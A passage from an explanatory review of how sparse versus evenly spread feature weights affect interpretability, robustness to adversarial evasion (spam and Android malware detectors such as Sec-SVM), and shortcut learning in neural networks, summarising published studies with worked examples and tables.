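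Faletto and Bien solve this by counting a run as a vote for a group if it selects any of the group's members. The final model then uses an average of the members. Averaging noisy copies can improve ordinary accuracy as well as protect against failures. In their simulation, each proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden signal. By their formula, the best single proxy leaves 19% of the signal's variance unexplained, but an average of all ten leaves only about 2%, because the proxies' separate errors largely cancel.

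*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) instead proposes a method that returns several short models and identifies the features that can replace each other. Suppose features 1 and 3 drive the outcome, while 2 is nearly a copy of 1 and 4 is nearly a copy of 3. The method aims to report all four combinations, (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4), and to mark 1 and 2 as substitutes for each other, and 3 and 4 likewise. This is arguably the most useful output for an auditor, who gets short lists and learns that the choice between them is arbitrary. But it doesn't make any of the models more robust, because each still relies on a single copy of each signal.

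### What sparse fits leave out

Features that overlap only partly create a more serious problem, because a dropped feature may contain information that its substitute lacks. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) studies this with generalized additive models (GAMs), which give each feature its own curve and add up the heights of the curves. An auditor can read such a model from one graph per feature. The paper mainly compares two versions of a method that builds the curves in small steps. The dense version refines each feature's curve in turn. The sparse version always refines whichever curve reduces the error most, so strong features tend to absorb the information that weaker, correlated ones share with them.

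The two versions were almost equally accurate across ten datasets, averaging 86.6 and 86.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. But their graphs could give very different impressions. In data on reoffending by defendants in Broward County, Florida, the dense version showed clear effects of race and sex, while the sparse version showed little or none. An auditor could conclude from the flat curves that the data contain no racial pattern, even if the model picks one up through a proxy such as a postcode. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend dense GAMs for finding bias in data, although the sparse graph correctly shows that the model makes little direct use of race.

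They also compared how well the models predicted outcomes for different groups, and retrained the dense version without race. The table shows how much the loss rose relative to the full dense version. The Adult dataset contains American census records, which are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset and group | People | Sparse version | Dense version without race |
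|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| Reoffending, white | 2,103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reoffending, Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Reoffending, Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| Adult, white | 27,816 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Adult, Indian/Eskimo | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Adult, other | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

A feature that matters only to a small group hardly affects the average loss, so a method that looks for the largest overall improvement is unlikely to use it. The results mostly fit this explanation, but the evidence is limited. The reoffending figures for Asian and Native American defendants come from 31 and 11 people, and the sparse version was better for the Native American defendants. On the Adult data the sparse version was worse for everybody, so only part of the increase for small groups is specific to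 them. Removing race is a cleaner test because it changes a single feature, and it raised the loss for the Indian/Eskimo group by 5.6% while barely changing the overall loss.

Sparse methods can also miss local patterns. In hospital records, the dense version found that the risk of death dips when systolic blood pressure passes about 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. FLAM, a method that applies an ℓ1 penalty to the jumps in each curve, flattened these dips. But FLAM did best when Chang and colleagues generated labels from known curves and measured how closely each method recovered those curves in its worst case. It averaged 53.8, compared with 38.1 for the dense version and 22.8 for the sparse one. FLAM also uses few features, so the way a method achieves sparsity seems to matter as much as the degree of sparsity.

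### When learning sparse features overfits

Neural networks can learn their own features as well as choose among given ones, and this can produce unintended sparsity. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, studied networks with one layer of neurons between input and output. A feature here is the direction in the input that a neuron responds to, so a network with few features can still use every pixel.

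If the initial weights are small, training changes these directions substantially, and the network ends up using a limited number of them. If the initial weights are large, the directions barely move and the network fits the data by combining many nearly random ones, which researchers call lazy training. The sparse outcome is directly connected to the lasso, because an ℓ2 penalty on all the parameters of such a network is equivalent to an ℓ1 penalty on the neurons' output weights. The ℓ2 penalty spreads weight across the inputs of a linear model, but here it concentrates weight on a few neurons.

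Learning features helps a lot when the answer depends on only a few of the inputs. But on standard image datasets, fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every pixel as input, made more errors on new images when they learned features than when they trained lazily. Petrini and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. A slightly stretched or bent picture of a shoe still shows a shoe, so a good classifier's output should hardly change. Each neuron in these networks contributes a function with a sharp kink. A sum of many such functions can be nearly flat where it needs to be, but a sum of a few leaves bumps between the training examples.

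They calculated how much worse feature learning does on random smooth functions on a sphere. For a sufficiently smooth function on an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, the expected error falls as n^−3 under lazy training and as n^−2.5 under feature learning, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the training data divides the error by 8 under lazy training and by about 5.7 under feature learning. For rough functions the two methods improve at the same rate, because flatness no longer helps. The derivation is based on approximations that they checked with simulations, not on a complete proof. They also tested trained image classifiers and found that slightly deforming the images changed the lazy networks' outputs less than the feature-learning networks' outputs, as the explanation predicts.

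The failure appears when a simple network has to represent a smooth pattern with too few pieces. It occurs on ordinary test images, without any attacker, broken input or shift in the data. Modern image classifiers, whose architecture is better suited to images, do benefit from learning features.

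## Which attacks favour sparse weights and which favour even weights?

People who send spam or malware study the filters that block them, then change their messages and files to get through. How well this works depends on the filter's weights and on which changes the attacker can make. For linear models, an exact formula gives the worst case. It shows that even weights are more robust to sparse attacks, while sparse weights can be more robust to dense ones.

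### How far an attacker can lower a score

A linear filter computes a score by adding a constant to the weighted sum of its features, w·x, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. An attacker who changes the features by δ changes the score by w·δ. The attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as possible, but a budget ε limits the size of δ.

Suppose the budget limits the ℓ1 norm, so that the changes to all features may add up to at most ε. Changing feature i by one unit lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the attacker should spend everything on the feature with the largest weight. The score then drops by ε‖w‖∞. If the budget instead limits the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every feature by up to ε and should push each one in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖1. With an ℓ2 budget, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight and lowers the score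 by ε‖w‖2. The general rule for an ℓp budget is:

largest drop in score = ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the smallest budget that brings the score down to zero. Take the toy scorers A, with a weight of 1 on one feature, and B, with a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 features. If every feature equals 1, both scores start at 1, and the smallest budgets are:

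| Budget limits | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 1 | 100 |
| Euclidean size of the change (ℓ2) | 1 | 10 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each feature ranges from −1 to 1. Flipping A's only feature from 1 to −1 changes its score from 1 to −1. Flipping one of B's features lowers its score only from 1 to 0.98, and an attacker needs 51 flips to make it negative. But lowering every feature by 0.1 reduces both scores to 0.9.

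B does at least as well as A in every row, but only because each of its features is as strong as A's. If B's features averaged 0.3, its score would start at 0.3, and lowering every feature by 0.3 would reduce it to 0. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score of all models with the same ℓ1 norm by the same amount, so the safest of them is the one with the highest score before the attack, which is the model that puts all its weight on the strongest feature.

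### Matching the penalty to the attack

The formula suggests penalising whichever norm multiplies the attacker's budget. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved that a common training method already does this. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where the label y is 1 or −1. The loss is zero when the model is right by a margin of at least 1, and it rises linearly as y × score falls below 1.

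Imagine an adversary who shifts the training cases, with the sizes of all the shifts adding up to at most c. If the adversary measures each shift with the ℓp norm, training against the worst shifts is the same as minimising

total hinge loss + c‖w‖q

An optimal attack uses the whole budget on one training case that the model already gets wrong. Each unit the attack takes off that case's score for the right answer adds a unit of loss, so the loss rises by c‖w‖q. Such a case exists because the theorem assumes that no linear model classifies every training case correctly.

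| Expected change | Norm to penalise | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | Many of equal size |
| Dense, Euclidean (ℓ2) | ℓ2 | Small, rarely zero |
| Dense, capped per feature (ℓ∞) | ℓ1 | Many exactly zero |

The adversary in this theorem has one budget to spread across the whole training set, whereas a real malware author can alter every malicious file. A designer can therefore use the theorem to choose which norm to penalise, but it gives no guarantee against a particular attack on new files. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because giving each training case its own could multiply the total disturbance by as much as the number of cases, which they consider too pessimistic for ordinary noise.

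In their paper on the lasso, Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting numbers. Let X be the table of training data, with one column per feature, and y the list of correct answers. Noise may change each column by up to c, measured with the ℓ2 norm. In the worst case, the noise in every column lines up with the errors that the model already makes, and the total error becomes

‖y − Xw‖2 + c‖w‖1

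This is the lasso with an unsquared error, which changes only the strength of the penalty. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if it stays useful under every allowed disturbance. The noise can affect all columns at once, so the lasso protects against a dense disturbance. Splitting the weight between two copies of a feature does not help, because the worst noise pushes both copies in the same direction.

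The same paper also covers an adversary with a limit on the total noise across all columns. This adversary would put all the noise into the column with the largest weight, so the penalty becomes c‖w‖∞. The theory that explains the lasso's robustness therefore leads to a penalty that favours even rather than sparse weights when the adversary changes. According to *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014), the elastic net's ℓ1 part protects against noise with a separate limit for each feature, and its ℓ2 part protects against noise with a limit for the table as a whole.

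### One strong feature against a hundred weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which relying on many features fails badly. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak, and each is random noise with variance 1 around a small mean with the same sign as the label.

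If 100 weak features are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, any one of them has the right sign only about 62% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.6 against the label. The average of the weak features moves from 0.3 to −0.3 and is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 when it is right, so it keeps its sign and its 95% accuracy. The ranking reverses under a sparse attacker whose changes can total at most 2 across all features. This attacker can flip the strong feature whenever that feature is right, but can move the average of the 100 weak features by only 2/100 = 0.02.

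| Attack | Strong feature alone | Average of 100 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.9% |
| Every feature shifts by 0.6 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Changes add up to 2 | 0% | 99.7% |

Which weights do better under a dense attack also depends on the attack's size. If every feature shifts by 0.1, the weak features together are still right 97.7% of the time, which makes them more accurate than the strong one. The strong feature is more accurate when the shift exceeds about 0.14.

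Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve this problem. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. But when an attacker reverses the weak features in a case where the strong one is right, the result looks exactly like an ordinary case with the opposite label where the strong one is wrong. The classifier follows the weak features again and gets the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data doesn't raise these limits, because they come from the features themselves.

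Ordinary training provably leads to the vulnerable solution. If the weak features are slightly stronger (a mean of at least 0.4 when there are 100 of them), an SVM reaches more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under one. Adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst allowed version of each input, instead produces a classifier that is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, and it needs no sparsity penalty to do so.

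A test on images of handwritten digits gave a similar pattern. An ordinary linear classifier put weight even on pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while a robust one left those pixels out. Ordinary training on only the pixels well correlated with the label also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robustness. In this setting, the model with fewer features is harder to break with a dense attack, and its features are easier to list.

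### Evening out a malware detector

Malware authors usually change only a few features, because every change to an app risks breaking it. Drebin, an Android malware detector, is a linear SVM. Demontis and colleagues hardened it by capping the size of every weight, and called the result Sec-SVM. The cap limits ‖w‖∞, and therefore how much any single change can shift the detector's score.

The dataset contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. Each training run used 30,000 apps and the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. The simulated attacker knew all the weights and, starting with the largest, added features that made an app look harmless and removed ones that made it look malicious. The attacker could remove features found in an app's code but not those in its manifest, the file where an app declares its components and the permissions it needs.

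The researchers measured detection at a threshold where 1% of harmless apps cause a false alarm. The standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard SVM.

They also tested bagging, an older way of evening out weights. They trained 50 linear SVMs, each on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features, and averaged their outputs. Any dominant feature is missing from about half of the models, which must then rely on substitutes. Because every model is linear, the ensemble is equivalent to a single linear model with averaged weights and takes no more computation to run. It had the highest detection rate without an attack, above 96%, but was less robust than Sec-SVM. One change can lower a model's score by at most its largest weight, which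 averaged 2.5 in the standard SVM, about 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

The cap changed the kind of attack as well as its length. Against the standard SVM, the most common changes were additions, such as requests for permissions that malware rarely uses. Against Sec-SVM, the most common were removals of suspicious function calls, because the tuned version had a tighter cap on weights that count towards labelling an app harmless. Removals are harder in practice, since the attacker has to hide or replace working code without breaking the malware.

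Uneven weights did little harm when changes to the malware weren't aimed at the detectors. When a commercial tool obfuscated malware without any knowledge of the detectors, every detector still caught at least 90% of it. But an attacker who can make very many changes gives malware the same features as a harmless app, and then no choice of weights can separate the two.

This experiment compares uneven weights with even ones and doesn't include a model with a sparsity penalty. Drebin's standard SVM uses an ℓ2 penalty, so its weakness comes from a few very large weights rather than from sparsity.

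### Buying back some sparsity

The companion paper by Demontis and colleagues does test sparse models. It also proposes a compromise, which they call an octagonal penalty after the shape it makes when plotted for two weights:

penalty = (1 − ρ)‖w‖1 + ρ‖w‖∞

The ℓ1 part removes features and the ℓ∞ part evens out the weights that remain. Raising ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, increases security but reduces sparsity.

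A third toy scorer, C, shows why the compromise can work. It puts a weight of 0.1 on each of ten features and ignores the other 90. At ρ = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.505 for B, so most of the reduction comes from going from one feature to ten. It takes six flips to turn C's score negative, compared with one for A and 51 for B. An auditor can still read C's ten features, so C may be good enough if attackers can rarely flip six features.

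Demontis and colleagues compared five penalties for SVMs (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, elastic net and octagonal) on two security tasks. The spam filter used 200 words, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF malware detector counted occurrences of 114 keywords that describe a file's contents, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing one can corrupt the file. They trained each classifier on 250 legitimate and 250 malicious examples and repeated the procedure five times.

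The ℓ∞ penalty gave the most secure classifiers on both tasks, as the theory predicts for sparse attacks. The octagonal penalty gave somewhat less secure classifiers but set many more weights to zero. The researchers had tuned it to accept a small loss of security only in return for much sparser weights, so the result shows a useful compromise exists on these tasks, at least against an attacker who knows the model. It doesn't show how many features a designer needs in general.

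They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 so that classifiers would take it for an 8. The ℓ∞ and octagonal versions resisted a sparse attack better, while the ℓ2 and elastic-net versions resisted a dense attack better. This agrees with the dual-norm rule, but the result comes from one illustrative image. The dense attack had an ℓ2 budget, for which the rule recommends an ℓ2 penalty, so the experiment did not test the claim that an ℓ1 penalty is best against an ℓ∞ attack.

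### What an even model shows an auditor

Nonlinear models have no fixed list of weights, but they have attributions for each decision. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tested whether apps with more even attributions are harder to disguise. They trained five detectors on Drebin's features, using one collection of apps from 2010–2012 and another, Tesseract, from 2014–2016. The attacker could only add features.

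For each malicious app, they compared the evenness of its attributions with a robustness score, which averages the detector's performance over increasing numbers of added features. Of their two measures of evenness, the table uses the one based on how quickly the attributions add up when sorted from largest to smallest. The attributions come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from an empty app to the real one. In a linear model, each attribution is the feature's weight times its value.

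| Detector | Correlation, 2010–2012 apps | Correlation, 2014–2016 apps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The link between even attributions and robustness is clear on the older apps. On the newer ones it is weaker for all four linear detectors and nearly disappears for ridge. It also depends on how the auditor computes attributions. The plain gradient measures only the model's local sensitivity to each feature, so in a linear model it is the same for every app and can't distinguish between them. For the nonlinear SVM on the newer apps, the evenness of the gradient had a correlation of −0.78 with robustness. Where the link holds, using attributions instead of simulated attacks could save a lot of computation.

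Melis and colleagues list the top ten attributions for a malicious app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Both detectors catch it, but their explanations look quite different:

| | Nonlinear SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attribution | 10.35% | 3.51% |
| Tenth largest | 3.49% | 3.39% |
| Top ten together | 62% | 34% |
| Evenness of attributions | 0.22 | 0.66 |

In the nonlinear SVM, the permission to send text messages ranks first, explaining about 10% of the decision, which points the auditor to what the app does. In Sec-SVM, the same permission ties with three other features at 3.51%, so the ranking means little. Ten features explain barely a third of the decision, and at 3.5% each, it would take at least fifteen to explain half. This makes Sec-SVM harder to audit, though the two detectors also differ in that one is nonlinear.

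Sec-SVM may be easier to audit than its list of ten features makes it look. Five of the ten are components whose names begin with the same package name, and together they account for 17%, so an auditor who groups them has one fairly large reason to inspect. The list is also simpler in one respect, because all ten features count towards malware, whereas four of the nonlinear SVM's top ten count towards a harmless app.

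The difference between the detectors is small for a second malicious app. An attacker needs to add at least 31 features to disguise the app from the nonlinear SVM and at least 39 from Sec-SVM. The nonlinear SVM already spreads its attributions widely for this app, with none above 2%.

### When evenness misleads

The usual evenness score doesn't account for what an attacker can change. In the PDF experiment, the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. If an attacker can only add keywords, a large weight on a keyword that signals malware doesn't help them, because adding that keyword makes the file look more malicious. They can evade detection only by adding keywords that make the file look harmless, and the evenness score doesn't separate the two kinds of weight.

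In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) trained 200 linear spam filters on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the average number of words that an attacker had to change.

The dual-norm formula helps to explain this. With d features and evenness E = ‖w‖1 / (d‖w‖∞), the smallest ℓ1 change that brings a positive score to zero is

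score / ‖w‖∞ = (score / ‖w‖1) × d × E

Evenness is one factor in this product, and the other is how high the message scores relative to the total size of the weights. A filter with very even weights is still easy to evade if most spam scores barely above the threshold. Filters trained in the same way may also differ little in evenness, in which case the other factor would dominate. Melis and colleagues used attributions for individual apps, which reflect the features each app contains. This may be why they found a link and Zhang and colleagues did not.

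Zhang and colleagues also changed how features are selected, because earlier work had found that ordinary feature selection can make a filter easier to evade even when accuracy stays the same. At each step, their procedure simulates an attack and adds the feature that gives the best combination of accuracy and the number of changes an attacker must make to evade the filter.

The comparison covered filters with 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, chosen from 500. At each size, filters built with attack-aware selection were about as accurate as those built with ordinary selection when there was no attack, and did significantly better under attack. Both filters used the same number of words, so the gain came from choosing different ones. This is direct evidence against treating the number of features as a measure of robustness. An attacker who could change 20 words still evaded the filters almost every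 time, so careful selection made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

On PDF files, the method also did better in most comparisons, although some differences were not statistically significant. It favoured keywords common in malware, which are useful because an attacker can't remove them. For an auditor, this is better than evening out the weights, because the list of keywords can stay short.

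### Working apps and newer malware

Most of these experiments simulate attacks by changing entries in a list of features, but a real attacker has to change the app itself, which is harder. Attackers can add new strings in dead code, which never runs, without affecting what the app does. But Melis and colleagues point out that a detector could ignore strings from such code, which would force attackers to alter the parts that run.

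*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) addressed this problem by attacking the apps themselves. The altered apps must still do their job and must survive a detector's cleanup. The study targeted both Drebin and Sec-SVM, since an attacker has to modify more features to get past Sec-SVM. These requirements can make a long list of changes much harder to make than it looks in a simulation, which should help a detector with even weights. However, a single inserted piece of code can introduce many features at once, in which case counting features overstates the attacker's work.

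Later evaluations treat the two kinds of attack as different problems. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with separate tracks for attacks on feature lists, attacks on real apps, and drift, the gradual change in apps over time. *REPLICANT* (2026) ran 379,680 attack evaluations on real apps, against detectors that include Sec-SVM, random forests and neural networks. It also notes that drift in malware is partly evasion, because malware writers keep adapting to avoid detection. A detector may therefore face a sparse attack on one file and a broad change in malware over the following years.

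Even weights were designed for the first of these. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of drift in Android malware, found that detectors were substantially less accurate on apps from periods they had not been trained on. The tested models included linear SVMs, decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. Models that combined an app's static contents, runtime behaviour and code structure lost less accuracy in later years.

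Combining different kinds of evidence spreads reliance more widely than capping weights, which can leave a detector dependent on a single kind. All of Sec-SVM's features, for example, come from reading an app's files without running it. As Demontis and colleagues acknowledge, malware that hides or encrypts its code well enough can defeat this kind of analysis altogether, however evenly the detector weights its features.

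## Are shortcuts a case of relying on too few features?

A spurious feature predicts the label in training but may stop doing so elsewhere, and a shortcut is a decision rule built on one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. These networks seem to use too few features, since the lungs were also in the images and would have provided other evidence when the tokens stopped predicting the label. Spreading reliance over more features sometimes does remove shortcuts, but in other experiments the model without the shortcut uses fewer features.

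### One easy cue is enough

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, deliberately added a shortcut to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added one pixel at the edge of each training image, whose position indicated the digit, but left the test images without it. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. In a second version, textured shiftMNIST, the background texture indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. The test error rose to 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing randomly among ten digits.

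Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for predicting the label, so once the network can do that from the pixel, it gets no further reward for using the digit. Their alternative loss pushes the network to use more features. It trains a second classifier to predict the label from the information the network leaves unused, and penalises the network when that classifier succeeds. On a network built for the purpose, the new loss cut the error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

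The experiment doesn't explain why the model relies on the pixel rather than the digit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute such results to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They built a dataset with 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. One is linear, so positive values mean one class and negative values the other. The other 49 are harder because their values fall into five bands and the class alternates from band to band, so no single threshold separates the classes.

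Shah and colleagues then scrambled features, much as Fisher and colleagues do to measure reliance. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' ranking of the cases from perfect to chance. Scrambling all 49 complex features at once did not affect the ranking. When the linear feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones. Raising the number of complex features to 249 did not change the results.

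Shah and colleagues prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a simplified version of the data, its weights on the complex feature stay close to their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more generally and showed that such networks have it.

Simplicity bias can lower accuracy even when the data distribution doesn't change. In another test, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still relied on the linear feature and had about 95% accuracy on new data. This reliance also made them easy to attack. A classifier that averaged all d features would withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to a size that grows with √d, the same advantage toy scorer B has over scorer A, but a perturbation of fixed size was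 enough to fool the trained networks. When Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that worked on many inputs, 99.6% of it was in the linear feature.

### How one feature starves the others

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe a mechanism that can produce this behaviour. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with that weight. Let m be the score multiplied by the correct label (1 or −1), so that m is large when the network is confidently right. For cross-entropy,

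loss = log(1 + e^−m)

strength of the training signal = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start m is near 0, and every training case gives a signal of 0.5 to all the features it contains. If the network learns an easy feature first and m reaches 5, the signal falls to 0.007, about 75 times weaker, for the hard features as well as the easy one. The hard features are still predictive, but the loss is already so low that learning them barely reduces it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper that coined the term gradient starvation, described the same effect between common and rare features in a class.

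A small change in the data can make a network rely on one feature instead of two. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and the line ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight penalties and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) did not restore the curved boundary. They also proved that, in a simplified, nearly linear network with two overlapping features, the stronger one feature is, the weaker the trained network's response to the other.

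Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on squared weights with a penalty on squared scores. This discourages the network from pushing m higher with one feature. They tested it on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier based on shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

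The improved network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colour, both networks were right just 9.4% of the time. But the improved network was less confident about colour, so its response to shape could outweigh its response to colour when both were present. This is the best case for the view that shortcuts come from using too few features, since the network improved by adding a good feature while keeping the bad one. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers used the test conditions to tune all the methods they compared. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to learning chess from a book that marks the best moves with red arrows. They think learning to follow the arrows does no harm as long as the learner also learns chess.

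### When more data helps and when it doesn't

A designer who suspects a shortcut may hope that more data will fix it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this works by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N training images that they already have. You can send a rule for working out the labels, plus corrections where the rule is unsure or wrong:

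total length = length of the rule + N × correction bits per label

This is the minimum description length principle, under which the best rule is the one with the smallest total. A complex rule costs more once but may save bits on every label, so it becomes the better choice when

N > extra length of the complex rule / bits saved per label

In their first experiment, networks had to tell whether a digit was below 5. Shape always indicated the answer, while colour indicated it in 75% of images, so a rule based on colour needs another 0.81 bits per image to correct its errors. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total description above 1,000/0.81, or about 1,230 images. The trained networks did switch from colour to shape as the number of training images grew.

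If the shortcut fits every training label, as the pixel does in shiftMNIST, the complex rule can't fit them any better, and adding similar data won't change that. The designer needs cases in which the shortcut fails. The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on a feature that was right 95% of the time. Their training set was large enough to learn the complex features by themselves, but perhaps too small for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity.

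More data can also move a network from a robust feature to a less robust combination of features. In the second experiment, shape predicted the label correctly for only 85% of the images. Green meant a low digit in images from one source and a high digit in images from the other, so colour alone was useless. A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the source, so colour and watermark together determined every label. This rule was long, because a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns to use it. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, and on colour and watermark when they had more. The watermark rule can fail on images from a new source, so here a smaller dataset gave a more robust model.

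Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from how quickly a network learns the feature on its own. This requires training many networks, so they used small ones and simple images. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features. In practice, the networks shifted gradually and used a mixture near the switching point.

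### Features that are present but underweighted

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network with a shortcut often does learn the other features, although gradient starvation suggests that it never properly learns them. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training birds are on the background that matches their type. A network trained on these images had 73.8% accuracy in its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. The same network reached 93.7% when the researchers put the birds on plain grey. It could recognise the birds, but a misleading background often outweighed them.

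The researchers then replaced the network's last layer, which combines its internal features into a decision, with a new one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
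| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction between sentences) | Words like "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because shortcuts help on typical cases. The method also requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and label the groups.

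Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new layer with an ℓ1 penalty so that it could drop irrelevant features. The fix therefore changed which internal features the decision relied on, and probably reduced their number.

The Waterbirds and CelebA networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned useful features there. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could use the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always agreed with the label and the lower picture showed a car or truck, a new last layer did only about as well as one on a network that had only ever seen digits, which reached 61.4%, where guessing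 would give 50%. Shah and colleagues had studied this extreme case, and their conclusion holds there. A few exceptions in the training data seem to be enough for a network to learn the harder feature, but not enough for it to give that feature the right weight.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

Real images contain several shortcuts, and a designer may remove only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban or country types. Two cues, the background and an object next to the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow), each match the label in 95% of training images. Many methods that reduced the accuracy lost to one misleading cue increased the accuracy lost to the other.

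Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network. But it lowered the restyled network's overall accuracy by less (17.3 points against 26.7), so that network was more dependent on the watermark by only one of the two measures.

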